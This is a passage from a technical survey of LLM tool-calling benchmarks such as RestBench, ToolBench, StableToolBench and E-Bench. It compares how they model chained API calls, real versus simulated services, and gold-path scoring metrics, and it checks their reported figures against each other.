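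The rule was sensible, because a call with missing parameters fails, but it also removes many dependencies. If "Love Mariah" followed this rule, the request would include the user's id and the ids of the three songs, so the model could skip `GET /me` and the search. Only the dependency on the new playlist's id would remain, because the rule can't remove a dependency on something that an earlier call creates.

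In the prompt's main example of a multi-tool request, someone who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it asks for cat facts and NBA news to inspire the name, and for a hotel near their house in downtown Houston. The request requires three tools, but none depends on another's output, so the model could use them in any order. The hotel search may involve a short chain, since that tool has separate endpoints for finding locations, listing properties and getting their details. The single-tool prompt has a similar example, which asks for today's weather, how often it rains in Ohio in September, and news about climate change.

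Some of the experts' examples do contain a chain. In one, a blogger wants words drawn in ASCII art, which is made of ordinary keyboard characters. The model has to fetch the list of available styles and then draw the words in those styles. Each prompt gave ChatGPT three examples, picked at random from 12 for single-tool requests or 36 for multi-tool requests, so it probably received examples with and without dependencies. The examples also had other faults. One asks for local hotels, but none of its four tools can find a hotel.

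Dependencies between different tools are therefore probably rare in ToolBench, and dependencies within a tool are probably more common. This is an inference from the prompts and from Qin and colleagues' remark that few tools on RapidAPI connect with each other. Basu and colleagues likewise group ToolLLM with benchmarks of "simpler or isolated API calls", but they give no count. ToolBench has 469,585 real calls for 126,486 requests, or 3.7 per request, but this doesn't show whether the calls depend on each other, because a list of unrelated lookups can be that long too. A better test would be to search the recorded paths for parameter values that appear in an earlier reply but not in the request.

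*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this uncertainty by separating multi-call questions that require chaining from those that don't. Its benchmark imitates chatbots for banks, shops, airlines and other businesses. It has 456 easy questions that need one call, and 188 medium questions that need several calls but supply all the parameters, much as ToolBench's prompts required. The 85 hard questions, fewer than a third of those that need several calls, require values from earlier replies. For example, to update a delivery's status, the model first has to retrieve the package's id. People wrote the medium and hard questions by hand.

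Results from the other ToolBench suggest that needing several calls doesn't by itself make a task much harder. Given the documentation but no examples, GPT-4 succeeded on 81.3% of the single-call Open Weather tasks and 76.6% of the multi-call Home Search tasks. With examples and a better prompt, it reached 99% and 98%. On WebShop, where each action depends on the last page, it scored zero both times. Chaining may be only part of the reason. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, the older model text-davinci-003 scored 38.4 on 100 WebShop tasks without examples, so Xu and colleagues' setup in ToolBench probably also held GPT-4 back.

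### Why the comparison tables disagree

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones, and these tables often contradict each other. The table in the API-Bank paper has a criterion for whether a benchmark involves several calls, which API-Bank meets and APIBench doesn't. The table in *ToolLLM* instead has a criterion for whether a benchmark involves several tools, which neither benchmark meets. The table below shows how three papers classify four benchmarks.

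| Paper and criterion | APIBench | API-Bank | ToolBench (Qin) | ToolBench (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues: several tools | No | No | Yes | No |
| Qin and colleagues: multi-step reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues: tool dependency | No | No | No | Not listed |
| Song and colleagues (CallNavi): nested calls | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No |

Two benchmarks are called ToolBench, Qin's and Xu's, and the API-Bank paper lists both. Shen and colleagues list only one. They probably mean Qin's, because they criticize it for arranging its tools in a taxonomy, as RapidAPI does. CallNavi's table gives ToolBench 8 domains and 795 questions, which are the figures for Xu's.

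Some of the disagreements arise because the criteria differ. API-Bank can fail on "several tools" and pass on "multi-step reasoning" without contradiction. Its "No" for tool dependency is harder to defend, since `AddMeeting` can't work without the token from `GetUserToken`. Shen and colleagues may have meant that API-Bank's tasks weren't generated from a map of dependencies, which is true, but a reader would take the entry to mean that the tasks have no dependencies.

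Other entries look like mistakes. Qin and colleagues say that API-Bank has no API retrieval, although its two highest levels require the model to search for the API it needs. They also count a dataset called ToolAlpaca as multi-step but report an average of 1.0 reasoning steps for it.

CallNavi marks Xu's ToolBench "No" for nested calls, but Basu and colleagues counted 205 nested samples in it, all from WebShop and a robot task called Tabletop. Those two tasks have 100 and 105 test cases, so Basu and colleagues must have counted every case in both as nested. They may have classified whole tasks without checking each case for a dependency. Still, WebShop's button ids come from pages that earlier calls return, so CallNavi's "No" can't be right for the benchmark as a whole.

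## Live, recorded and simulated APIs

When a model calls an API during a test, the reply can come from the real service, a program written for the benchmark, a recording of an earlier reply, or a second language model that imitates the service. This choice limits how the benchmark can score the result, because a reference answer is only useful if it is still correct when the model runs.

### Why the environment limits the score

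RestBench uses the live TMDB and Spotify services, so the answer to a question about today's most trending movie can be out of date tomorrow. Song and colleagues therefore stored API call paths instead of answers, and they needed people to judge whether a run had satisfied the user.

A gold path stays correct longer than a gold answer, but it can also go out of date. Spotify has changed its endpoints for apps in Development Mode, so a model that makes the right calls in such an app to create the "Love Mariah" playlist no longer matches the gold path. A live account also keeps the changes from each run. After ten runs of this task, the account contains ten "Love Mariah" playlists unless someone deletes them, so the eleventh run starts from a different state than the first.

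API-Bank avoids these problems with its own APIs and databases, which Li and colleagues reset before each evaluation. For APIs that need outside information, such as the search engine, they recorded the results of the queries in the test dialogues at one point in time and hard-coded them. The same query therefore always gets the same reply, so the annotated result stays correct. But the recordings cover only the annotators' queries, and a model could reasonably word a search differently.

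Writing APIs by hand is also slow. At the rate API-Bank's engineers worked, ToolBench's 16,464 endpoints would take about 22,000 person-days to write. ToolBench used the live endpoints on RapidAPI instead.

### What happened to ToolBench

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) checked whether those endpoints still worked. GPT-4 Turbo wrote calls to them, and the researchers sorted the replies by keywords such as "not found" or "unauthorized".

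| Result of the call | Endpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorized | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Changed parameters | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

The 44.4% figure understates RapidAPI's reliability. The parsing errors came from faults in ToolBench's local copy of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Without the parsing errors, about 60% of the calls succeeded. Some of the other failures may also have occurred because GPT-4 Turbo wrote bad calls.

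Scores had also fallen. Qin and colleagues trained a model called ToolLLaMA on ToolBench's paths and reported a pass rate of 57.0% with depth-first search on one group of 200 single-tool requests. Guo and colleagues got 34.0% with the same settings. Without the search, the pass rate was 25.0% in the first test and 15.0% in the second.

Broken endpoints may not explain all of ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop, because GPT-3.5 with depth-first search faced the same endpoints and its pass rate only fell from 54.5% to 53.2%. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the drop. The pass rate depends on a model judge and varies between runs, but three runs of GPT-3.5 with the search only ranged from 46.5% to 55.0%. Perhaps GPT-3.5 was better at working around failed calls.

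To measure the effect of broken APIs directly, the researchers disabled a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. Every call to a disabled tool returned a message that the API "did not return any useful information". On the same group of requests, scores fell considerably as more tools were disabled. This is stronger evidence than the reproduced scores, because the researchers changed only the availability of the tools. Two models tested on ToolBench a few months apart could therefore get different scores even if they were equally good.

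### StableToolBench's virtual server

Guo and colleagues' solution was to put a server of their own between the model and RapidAPI. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks in a cache, a store of earlier replies, for a call to the same endpoint with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored reply.
2. If it finds nothing, it tries the real API and returns the reply if the call succeeds.
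3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates it. The prompt contains the endpoint's documentation and up to five earlier calls from the cache, with their replies.
4. It stores the new reply, whether real or imitated, so that the next identical call gets the same one.

In February 2024, the cache held 164,980 replies. It covered about 97% of the calls in reruns of older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and between 76% and 91% for newer versions. A cache with only ToolBench's own recorded calls covered about 12%, so most of the coverage came from calls the researchers had added during their experiments. A new model that makes different calls will depend more on the real and simulated APIs.

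The researchers then repeated the disabled-tools experiment, this time with the virtual server and all six groups of test requests. Even with half of the sampled tools disabled, no method's average score changed by more than 1.9 points. The server makes scores more stable, but they can still differ from the scores models would get with the real services.

### What an imitated reply can get wrong

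*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has a useful checklist for comparing simulated replies with real ones. It covers format, facts, completeness, consistency with earlier calls, and the handling of empty results and errors. The last two are especially important for chained calls.

In StableToolBench, GPT-4 Turbo simulates API responses and is prompted to leave the error field empty and return "practical content". If the model being tested invents an id, the real service would reject it, but the simulated one may return a plausible record. The tested model can then continue as if it had looked up the id correctly, which is one of the mistakes a test of chained calls should catch.

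The prompt also leaves out the earlier calls in the run. If GPT-4 Turbo were simulating Spotify, it could return a playlist containing songs that the model being tested never added. A call that lists a playlist's tracks also has the same arguments before and after the model adds a song, so the cache would return the old list both times. These problems do little harm for a dictionary lookup, but they make the server unsuitable for tasks that change stored data and then read it back.

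Guo and colleagues tested how realistic imitated API replies are by showing three annotators pairs of real and imitated replies from 70 APIs. The annotators often couldn't tell which was real, and when they chose, they picked the imitation more often. In a second test, a person judged 90% of 50 imitated replies to be reasonable given the documentation, and 6% unreasonable. The researchers argue that an imitated weather service only needs to give a plausible temperature, not the true one. A plausible temperature is enough to test whether a model uses the reply, but a scorer can't then check the final answer against the real weather. Both tests assessed each imitated reply separately, so they could not detect replies that contradict each other.

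A better test is whether models get the same scores with imitated APIs as with real ones. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran several models on 158 new requests with the real APIs, with GPT-4o imitating them, and with MirrorAPI, a small language model trained on about 95,000 pairs of requests and replies. The models' scores with MirrorAPI were close to their scores with the real APIs, but their scores with GPT-4o were much lower. This suggests that an imitation can look convincing and still distort the results, although the earlier annotators had judged GPT-4 Turbo rather than GPT-4o.

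GPT-4o was particularly bad at simulating failed API calls. On APIs that MirrorAPI had not seen in training, GPT-4o's replies got an average rating of 5.9 out of 10 for calls that had succeeded on the real service, but 2.1 for calls that had failed. MirrorAPI's replies got 6.9 for successful calls and 8.3 for failed ones. However, MirrorAPI does not simulate connection problems, which a model has to handle when it uses a real service.

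Removing failures can also change which method scores best. In the 2023 trial by Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT did much better with depth-first search. In a 2025 version of StableToolBench with a specially trained MirrorAPI, GPT-4o scored 30.9% with the search and 32.0% without it. Guo and colleagues think the search lost much of its advantage because fewer APIs failed, so the model had less reason to go back and try something else. If so, part of ChatGPT's gain in the 2023 trial came from working around broken APIs.

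Scores are comparable only within one version of a benchmark. ToolLLaMA with the search averaged 46.6% in the 2024 paper and 22.9% in the 2025 paper, which used a different simulator and judge.

Simulated replies can also mislead a judge. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judge correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs with real tools but 91.3% with simulated ones. It correctly identified 87.5% of failed runs in both cases.

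Ordinary code can imitate a service more closely if someone studies how the service behaves. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked its coded versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. For each interaction, the simulator started in the same state that Lark had. The code reproduced the structure of Lark's replies, while a simpler simulator tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's specific ones.

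### MCP and recorded replies

Many newer benchmarks offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server lists its tools with a description and the parameters of each. Any program that follows the standard can pass this list to a model and send the model's calls to the server, so developers don't need to write a new connection for every service. MCP standardizes only the connection, so the server can get its data from a live website, a recording or an invented database.

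Live MCP servers have the same problems as the endpoints on RapidAPI. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with them by recording replies from 240 servers with 993 tools. A language model explored the servers and wrote tasks whose answers appeared in the replies it had received. During a test, a simulator replaces the servers. If a call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded reply. If it is only similar, a language model chooses a recorded reply or writes a new one based on the closest recordings. If the call differs in meaning from every recorded call, the simulator returns an error.

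In the evaluations by Lu and colleagues, the simulator rejected 34.7% of 124,765 calls, and 78.9% of the replies it did return were exact copies of real ones. StableToolBench tends to invent a reply to a bad call. Returning an error avoids this, but it can also block a valid call that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that about 24% of the calls in successful runs differed from the reference path, so the simulator does allow some alternatives.

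Recording also allows a question about changing information to have a fixed answer. If a task involves the weather, the simulator prioritizes the reply from which the researchers took the reference answer. The same method could fix the answer to the question about today's most trending movie by treating the day of the recording as "today".

However, Firefly only works with servers that neither remember earlier calls nor require a login. It also requires clear documentation and useful tools, and only 240 of about 3,000 servers met all four criteria. "Love Mariah" would need a server that Firefly excludes, because the user has to log in and the last call depends on a playlist that an earlier call created.

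### Filling a database along a graph

A benchmark can support tasks that change data by using a real database with invented contents. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, built three of these, modelled on Tencent's game Honor of Kings, its music service QQ Music and its meeting software Tencent Meeting. In the music database, an album has to refer to an existing artist, and a song to an existing album. If a language model wrote all the tables freely, it could easily produce songs from albums that don't exist. E-Bench prevents this by filling the tables in order:

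1. The researchers define the tables and the references between them.
2. A program turns the references into a graph and puts each table after the ones it refers to. Artists come before albums, and albums before songs.
3. A language model writes the rows. To fill a playlist, it receives the playlist and a sample of existing songs, and it can search the database for more. The database rejects any row that refers to a missing record.
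4. Scripts repair other mistakes, such as events in the wrong order or totals that don't add up.
5. The researchers add MCP tools for the tested model, such as searching for a song or creating a playlist, and check that they work correctly.

The three databases have 76,317 rows in total. Because the tools all use the same database, an id from one call works in the next, and a song the model adds to a playlist appears when the model checks the playlist again. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the database, so a scorer can compare the final data with a stored reference.

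Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 323 tasks with direct access to the data, but the tested models don't have this access. In one task, for example, a model may have to add the unavailable songs among the user's favourites to a playlist without being given their names or ids. The model has to find the input parameters with other calls, whereas ToolBench's requests were meant to supply them.

Consistent data can still be unrealistic. Outsiders can't easily check how closely these databases resemble the real products, because Zheng and colleagues keep the environments and tasks private so that nobody can train models on them.

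### Hidden steps and planned failures

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on services that are awkward to use. It has seven connected apps, including ones for messages, shopping, flights and stocks, with more than 150 interdependent tools. Another 150 or so tools do independent jobs such as arithmetic.

Some tools need a value from an earlier call. To send a message, for example, the model first has to look up the recipient's id. Other tools only work after a separate step. The model may have to unblock the recipient before it can send the message, and it can't sell shares until it has called a tool that waits for the user's password. The sale uses no output from the password call, so searching a path for copied values wouldn't reveal that the order of the two calls matters.

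A random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, determines the starting data, the failures and the clock. Runs with the same seed therefore have the same conditions, including the date that counts as "today". A different seed gives the apps different people, messages and permissions.

The starting data can also contain traps. A shopping cart may already have a banana in it, and a model that adds the requested item and pays for everything will buy the banana too. Li, Yang and colleagues found that models often made this kind of mistake by acting as if there were no existing data.

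In another task, the model has to like a contact's latest post, but the call fails because of a network problem. The reference solution calls `acc_network`, a tool that speeds up the app's network, and then tries again. GPT-5.1 told the user about the problem and stopped. It gave up too early, but a real app is unlikely to have such a tool, and waiting before trying again would often be enough.

Three people with experience of AI agents completed 93.6% of the tasks with the same tools and instructions, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3%. This shows that people can discover the hidden steps. Some of the invented data is unconvincing, such as a forecast of snow in Singapore at 26.1°C.

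### Realism, repeatability and cost

The table compares six of these environments.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Main cost | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestBench: live services | Real replies and errors | Low, because data and endpoints change | Upkeep and human raters | Path or human judgement |
| API-Bank: handwritten APIs | Working but simplified services | High | 98 person-days for 73 APIs | Effect and result of each call |
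| StableToolBench: cache and imitation | Mixture of real and plausible replies | High for cached calls, lower for new ones | Fees for the imitating model | Model judge |
| Firefly: recordings | Mostly real replies, but no tasks that change data | High, though a model handles inexact matches | About $47,000 for 5,144 tasks | Final answer |
| E-Bench: synthetic databases | Consistent but invented data | High | Designing and checking three databases | Final state |
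| ComplexMCP: synthetic apps | Invented data with planned failures | High with the same seed | Building the apps and annotating 47 tasks by hand | Final state |

The costs are hard to compare because they cover different work. Firefly's cost is about $9 per task, including the recordings, while API-Bank's $8 per dialogue covers only the annotation, not the programming. Synthetic databases become cheaper per task as researchers reuse them, and each of E-Bench's databases supports over 100 tasks. ComplexMCP's apps could also support many more than 47 tasks, but experts have to work out each solution by hand.

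A synthetic database is the best choice for comparing models fairly on tasks that change data, because every model can start from the same state. Its scores are a weaker guide to how a model would handle a real service that changes or fails in ways the designers didn't plan for. Researchers could check this by running a small set of similar tasks on live services, much as Guo and colleagues did with their 158 requests.

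## Scoring a model's calls against a gold path

A program can compare a model's calls with a gold path, so nobody has to read the result. The comparison needs rules about order, extra calls and parameter values, and these rules determine which mistakes the score catches and which good runs it rejects.

### The Correct Path Rate

In RestBench, a model's path is correct if it contains all the gold calls in the gold order, even if other calls come before, between or after them. The Correct Path Rate is the share of tasks where the model's path is correct.

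Only the endpoints count. Song and colleagues wrote the gold paths with placeholders, such as `GET /movie/{movie_id}/credits`, so there are no parameter values to compare. A program can check a path in one pass:

1. Replace the values in each address with placeholders, so that `GET /person/1769/movie_credits` becomes `GET /person/{person_id}/movie_credits`.
2. Start with the first call in the gold path.
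3. Go through the model's calls in order. Whenever one matches the current gold call, move on to the next gold call.
4. If every gold call finds a match, the path is correct. If the model's calls run out first, it is wrong.

Taking the earliest match is always safe, because it leaves as many calls as possible for the rest of the gold path.

### Counting extra calls

Since the test allows extra calls, it favours wasteful models. No gold path for Spotify has more than four calls, so a program that ran through all 40 endpoints four times in a row would match every gold path without reading a single request. Song and colleagues report waste separately, as the average number of extra calls:

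extra calls = (1 / N) × Σ (calls made − calls in the gold path)

N is the number of tasks in which the model satisfied the request, and the sum covers only those tasks. The sum rises by 2 when a model makes six calls and the gold path has four. It falls when the model finds a shorter path than the annotators did, which can hide extra calls on other tasks.

This average can't fairly compare systems that solve different tasks. Suppose systems A and B both solve the same ten easy tasks with no extra calls, and B also solves five hard tasks with three extra calls each. B averages 1.0 extra calls per solved task (15 calls over 15 tasks) and A averages 0, so B looks less efficient only because it also solved the hard tasks.

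Something similar may have happened in *GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training small models on a particular set of APIs. Before training, Llama2-13B satisfied 3.5% of the Spotify requests (two tasks) and averaged no extra calls. After training, it satisfied 28.1% and averaged 0.44 extra calls, so by this measure the training made it less efficient. A fairer comparison would average over only the tasks that both versions solved.

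### Three runs of "Love Mariah"

The table shows how three runs of this request would score. The gold path is `GET /search`, then `GET /me`, then the two POST calls, "create" and "add".

| Run | Calls in order | Correct path? | Request satisfied? | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the search | `GET /search`, `GET /search`, `GET /me`, create, add | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Finds the user first | `GET /me`, `GET /search`, create, add | No | Yes | 0 |
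| Searches for the wrong artist | `GET /search`, `GET /me`, create, add | Yes | No | Not counted |

The run that calls `GET /me` first makes exactly the same playlist as the gold path, but it fails. The scorer matches calls in the gold path's order, so it skips a `GET /me` that comes before `GET /search`, and this run has no later one. Only one of the three workable orders for these calls passes. Calling `GET /me` again after the search would make the run pass without changing the playlist.

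The run with the wrong artist could fill the playlist with Whitney Houston songs and still pass. A run that gives the playlist the wrong name could pass too, because the name is also a parameter value.

### RestBench's results in 2023

Song and colleagues tested five methods with text-davinci-003: RestGPT, ReAct, DEPS, Reflexion and an offline method that plans every call in advance. DEPS ("Describe, Explain, Plan and Select") revises its plan after feedback. Reflexion can make a second attempt after writing down what went wrong in the first. Human raters decided whether a run had satisfied the request.

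| Method | TMDB success | Spotify success | TMDB correct path | Spotify correct path | TMDB extra calls | Spotify extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 29.0% | 14.5% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| DEPS | 38.0% | 19.3% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| ReAct | 44.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Reflexion | 52.0% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 61.4% | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| RestGPT | 75.0% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 74.5% | 0.55 | 0.25 |

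RestGPT did best on every measure. Its 23-point lead over Reflexion in TMDB success is probably not due to chance. Its 13-point lead on Spotify amounts to about seven tasks and could be due to chance.

In most rows, the correct-path score is higher than the success rate. On TMDB, RestGPT found the correct path for 79 tasks but satisfied only 75 requests, so at least four runs made the right calls and still failed. Song and colleagues take this to mean that a method can plan the right calls but carry them out badly. The run that gave the album "A BEST" as the name of a song is probably an example, since its first call had already returned the right answer.

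ReAct, by contrast, satisfied 54.5% of the Spotify requests but found the correct path for only 49.1%, so at least three requests must have succeeded off the gold path. RestGPT showed the same pattern on TMDB when it used ChatGPT as its language model, with 68% success and 65% correct paths. The true number of such runs may be much higher in both cases, because each run that made the right calls but failed narrows the gap between the two rates.

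### 55 tasks or 57?

RestBench has 57 Spotify tasks, but some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 57. For example, RestGPT's success rate of 72.7% falls between 41 out of 57 (71.9%) and 42 out of 57 (73.7%). It matches 40 out of 55.

| Method | Success | Correct path | Number of tasks that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 8/55 = 14.5% | 20/55 = 36.4% | 55 |
| ReAct | 30/55 = 54.5% | 27/55 = 49.1% | 55 |
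| RestGPT | 40/55 = 72.7% | 41/55 = 74.5% | 55 |
| DEPS | 11/57 = 19.3% | 25/57 = 43.9% | 57 |
| Reflexion | 34/57 = 59.6% | 35/57 = 61.4% | 57 |

The only mismatch is DEPS's correct-path score, which the paper gives as 43.8%, probably because someone cut off the last digit instead of rounding. Perhaps the researchers tested DEPS and Reflexion later, after adding two tasks, and didn't rerun the other methods. Two tasks are too few to change the ranking. Even if ReAct had found the correct path on both missing tasks but failed them, it would still have more successes (30) than correct paths (29).

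### What RestGPT's errors do to its path

Most of the errors that Song and colleagues found in RestGPT came from the planner and the selector. The path test catches many of these. If the planner stops early, the last gold calls are missing, and if the selector picks the wrong endpoint, a gold call is usually missing too. The test doesn't check the value of an id, so it catches an invented one only if the model also skipped the call that should have supplied it.

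Replacing text-davinci-003 with ChatGPT led to more planning errors. On TMDB, this lowered the correct-path score by 14 points but success by only 7.

The path score depends on how well a system extracts values from API replies as well as on how well it plans. When the researchers removed RestGPT's code for extracting these values, its correct-path score on TMDB fell from 79% to 53%, and its success rate fell from 75% to 46%. The planner and selector were unchanged, but they had worse information to work with.

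In another experiment, Song and colleagues wrote 15 requests that ten TMDB endpoints could satisfy, then gradually added irrelevant endpoints. The other methods got worse as endpoints were added, while RestGPT hardly changed. With 15 requests, though, each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points.

### Scores that locate the error

The Correct Path Rate marks each task only as pass or fail, so a path missing one call scores the same as a path missing all of them. Other benchmarks score parts of the comparison separately.

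In NESTFUL, Basu and colleagues compare complete calls, including parameter values, using two scores. Partial sequence match measures how many of the model's calls match the gold sequence, and full sequence match requires the whole sequence to be identical. A low full score with a high partial score points to one or two bad calls in an otherwise correct chain.

These scores can also check whether a call uses the right earlier result. The expected value is then a reference such as `$var_1.result$`, so the match fails if the model refers to the wrong call. Separate F1 scores for function names and parameter names show whether the model chose the wrong function or gave the right one the wrong parameters.

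F1 combines precision, the share of the model's items that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference items that the model included. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the gold path has four tools and the model names those four plus one other, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.89.

In TaskBench, the model writes out a graph of the tools it would use and the links between them, and Shen and colleagues compute separate F1 scores for the tools and the links. For chains, they also count how many changes would turn the model's sequence into the gold one. Two more F1 scores cover the parameters, one for their names and one for names and values together. If a model planned "Love Mariah" with the wrong artist, its tools, links and parameter names could all be correct, and only the score for names and values together would fall.

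GPT-4 found tools more easily than links:

| TaskBench tools | Tools (F1) | Links (F1) | Parameter names (F1) | Names and values (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 81.5 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| Multimedia | 90.9 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 72.3 |
| Everyday services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 97.0 | 71.1 |

Shen and colleagues reported a gap of about 20 points between tool and link scores for all models, but it was often wider for weaker ones. On the Hugging Face part, Mistral-7B scored 66.0 for tools and 21.9 for links.

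Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a link counts only if the tools at both ends are right. If a model gets 80% of the tools right and its mistakes fall at random, it can get only about 64% of the links right, even if it always connects the right tools correctly. GPT-4's link scores are about 12 or 13 points below what this calculation predicts, so it seems to have some extra trouble with links.

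Links in the graph of everyday services are less informative because they show only that one service can follow another. GPT-4 scored 83.5 for links in chains of these services but 42.0 for links in branching structures. When the request doesn't determine the order, a link marked wrong may be as good as the gold one.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, built 5,670 requests around 1,228 tools from RapidAPI. Some requests need a chain of calls and others need independent calls. Each request with independent calls comes in an explicit version and an indirect one, which might ask for hotels "with good record" instead of asking to sort them by review score. The benchmark has several scores for the model's path:

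- **Exact match:** whether the tools are the same as in the gold path. Parameters don't count.
- **Inclusion:** the share of the gold tools that the model used.
- **Tool usage:** whether the parameters match the gold ones.
- **Trajectory satisfaction:** a model judge's rating of how well the path could solve the request, for use when there is no gold path.

He and colleagues also use a model judge to compare the final answer with a reference. The table shows their results for two models as percentages.

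| Model | Requests | Exact match | Inclusion | Tool usage | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Chained | 81.9 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude 4 | Independent, explicit | 84.6 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | Independent, indirect | 44.5 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | Chained | 58.3 | 72.4 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | Independent, indirect | 13.5 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 24.6 |

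With indirect requests, Claude 3.7 used more than half of the gold tools on average but rarely the exact set, so it would seem to have understood almost nothing if judged by exact match alone. Claude 4's tool usage fell by less than 5 points between explicit and indirect requests, while its exact match fell by 40 points, so its main difficulty was choosing the tools.

The scores also help to separate the types of failure that He and colleagues found. Some models made unnecessary calls. When asked about an airport in Zurich, for example, one model also fetched a list of every airport code, which breaks the exact match but leaves inclusion at 100%. Confusing similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music, lowers both scores. Ignoring a tool's parameters shows up mainly in the tool usage score.

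None of these scores shows when a run went wrong. *Prefix Executability* (2026) records the first call that fails, the type of error, and whether the run still succeeds. This distinguishes models that recover after a bad call from those that never do. This method requires more than a gold path, since someone has to determine whether each call can run.

### Allowing other valid paths

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a gold path is usually only one of several valid paths. In NESTFUL's problem about a circle on a square poster, a model could find the area by multiplying 3.4 by itself instead of calling `square_area`. The answer would be right, but the full sequence match would fail because one of the four calls wouldn't match. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that models lose points this way, and GPT-4o reached the right answer about twice as often as it matched the full sequence.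 *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* still reports both sequence scores, but its main measure on NESTFUL is the final answer.

If a model's calls differ from the gold path only in their order, a scorer can check them against a partial order, which specifies only the pairs of calls whose order matters. For "Love Mariah", these pairs are the three dependencies, so a partial order would allow all three workable orders. TaskBench's links can serve as a partial order when they represent real dependencies. He and colleagues store independent calls as unordered sets but keep a fixed order for chains.

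Other benchmarks ignore order. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs each gold call with the model's most similar call to the same tool. A conversation passes only if the model makes every gold call with the right parameters and reproduces every gold output. A conversation with the repeated search or the early `GET /me` would still pass, but one with the wrong artist would fail.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) also looks for each gold call anywhere in the run, but counts the path score only after checking the outcome, which makes it safer to ignore the order of calls. A model that tries to add songs before creating the playlist has no playlist id, so the attempt should fail, and the run should then fail the outcome check unless the model recovers. The benchmark also has an efficiency score that penalizes duplicate calls and compares the run with the shortest annotated path,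 so a model that made every gold call along with many useless ones would lose points.

A call to a different endpoint is harder to score than calls in a different order, because no reordering will make it match the gold path. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) turns a successful run into checkpoints, each of which can accept any tool from a set of equivalents. For Spotify, a set could contain both the old and new endpoints for creating a playlist, so a model that used either would pass. Other checkpoints require a certain value to appear in a reply or in the final message, however the model obtained it.

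He et al. instead removed most alternatives from the benchmark. If several tools did the same thing, such as searching for flights, they kept only one. This makes a mismatch with the gold path more likely to be a real mistake, but it removes a choice that models face on a marketplace like RapidAPI.

Lists of equivalents and extra gold paths help only with alternatives that somebody thought of. The table shows how strict the main measures are about other differences from the gold path.

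| Measure | Order | Extra calls | Parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestBench: Correct Path Rate | Must match | No effect | No effect |
| NESTFUL: full sequence match | Must match | Fail | Must match |
| TaskBench: F1 for tools and links | Matters only through links | Lower precision | Separate score |
| TRAJECT-Bench: exact match | Matters only in chains | Fail | Separate score |
| T1-Bench: pass | No effect | No effect | Must match |

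### Newer scores on RestBench

Researchers still use RestBench, but their path scores don't all measure the same thing. *ToolCoder* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the correct path rate as the proportion of gold tools that the model's calls include. By this description, a "Love Mariah" run without `GET /me` would score 75%, rather than the zero it would get under the original definition.

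Their numbers don't quite fit the description. Every Spotify path score in their main comparison equals a whole number of tasks out of 57, such as 78.95% for 45 tasks. Averaging partial scores would be unlikely to give whole numbers every time, so they may have counted only complete paths.

Ding and colleagues also tested RestGPT, with GPT-4o-mini as its language model. Success on TMDB rose from 75% in 2023 to 83%, but the path score fell from 79% to 49%. The newer model may have taken other routes, or the two groups may have matched the calls differently. The new description of the score can't explain the fall, because partial credit can't lower the score for the same runs. Any run that contains the whole gold path also includes all the gold tools.

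As a third measure for TMDB, Ding and colleagues ran the gold paths to get reference answers and checked whether the model's answers matched them. RestGPT's answers matched on only 33% of the tasks, so in at least half of all tasks, raters accepted an answer that didn't match the reference. The gap between success and matching answers was much smaller for their own system, which writes a Python program to make the calls. It had 85% success and 78% matching answers.

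*DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports path scores such as 94.8% for the 100 TMDB tasks. Counting only fully correct paths would give a whole-number percentage, so this score probably includes partial credit. The paper's trained agent satisfied 89% of the TMDB requests when it received the right tools, but 55% when it had to search for them in a large collection.

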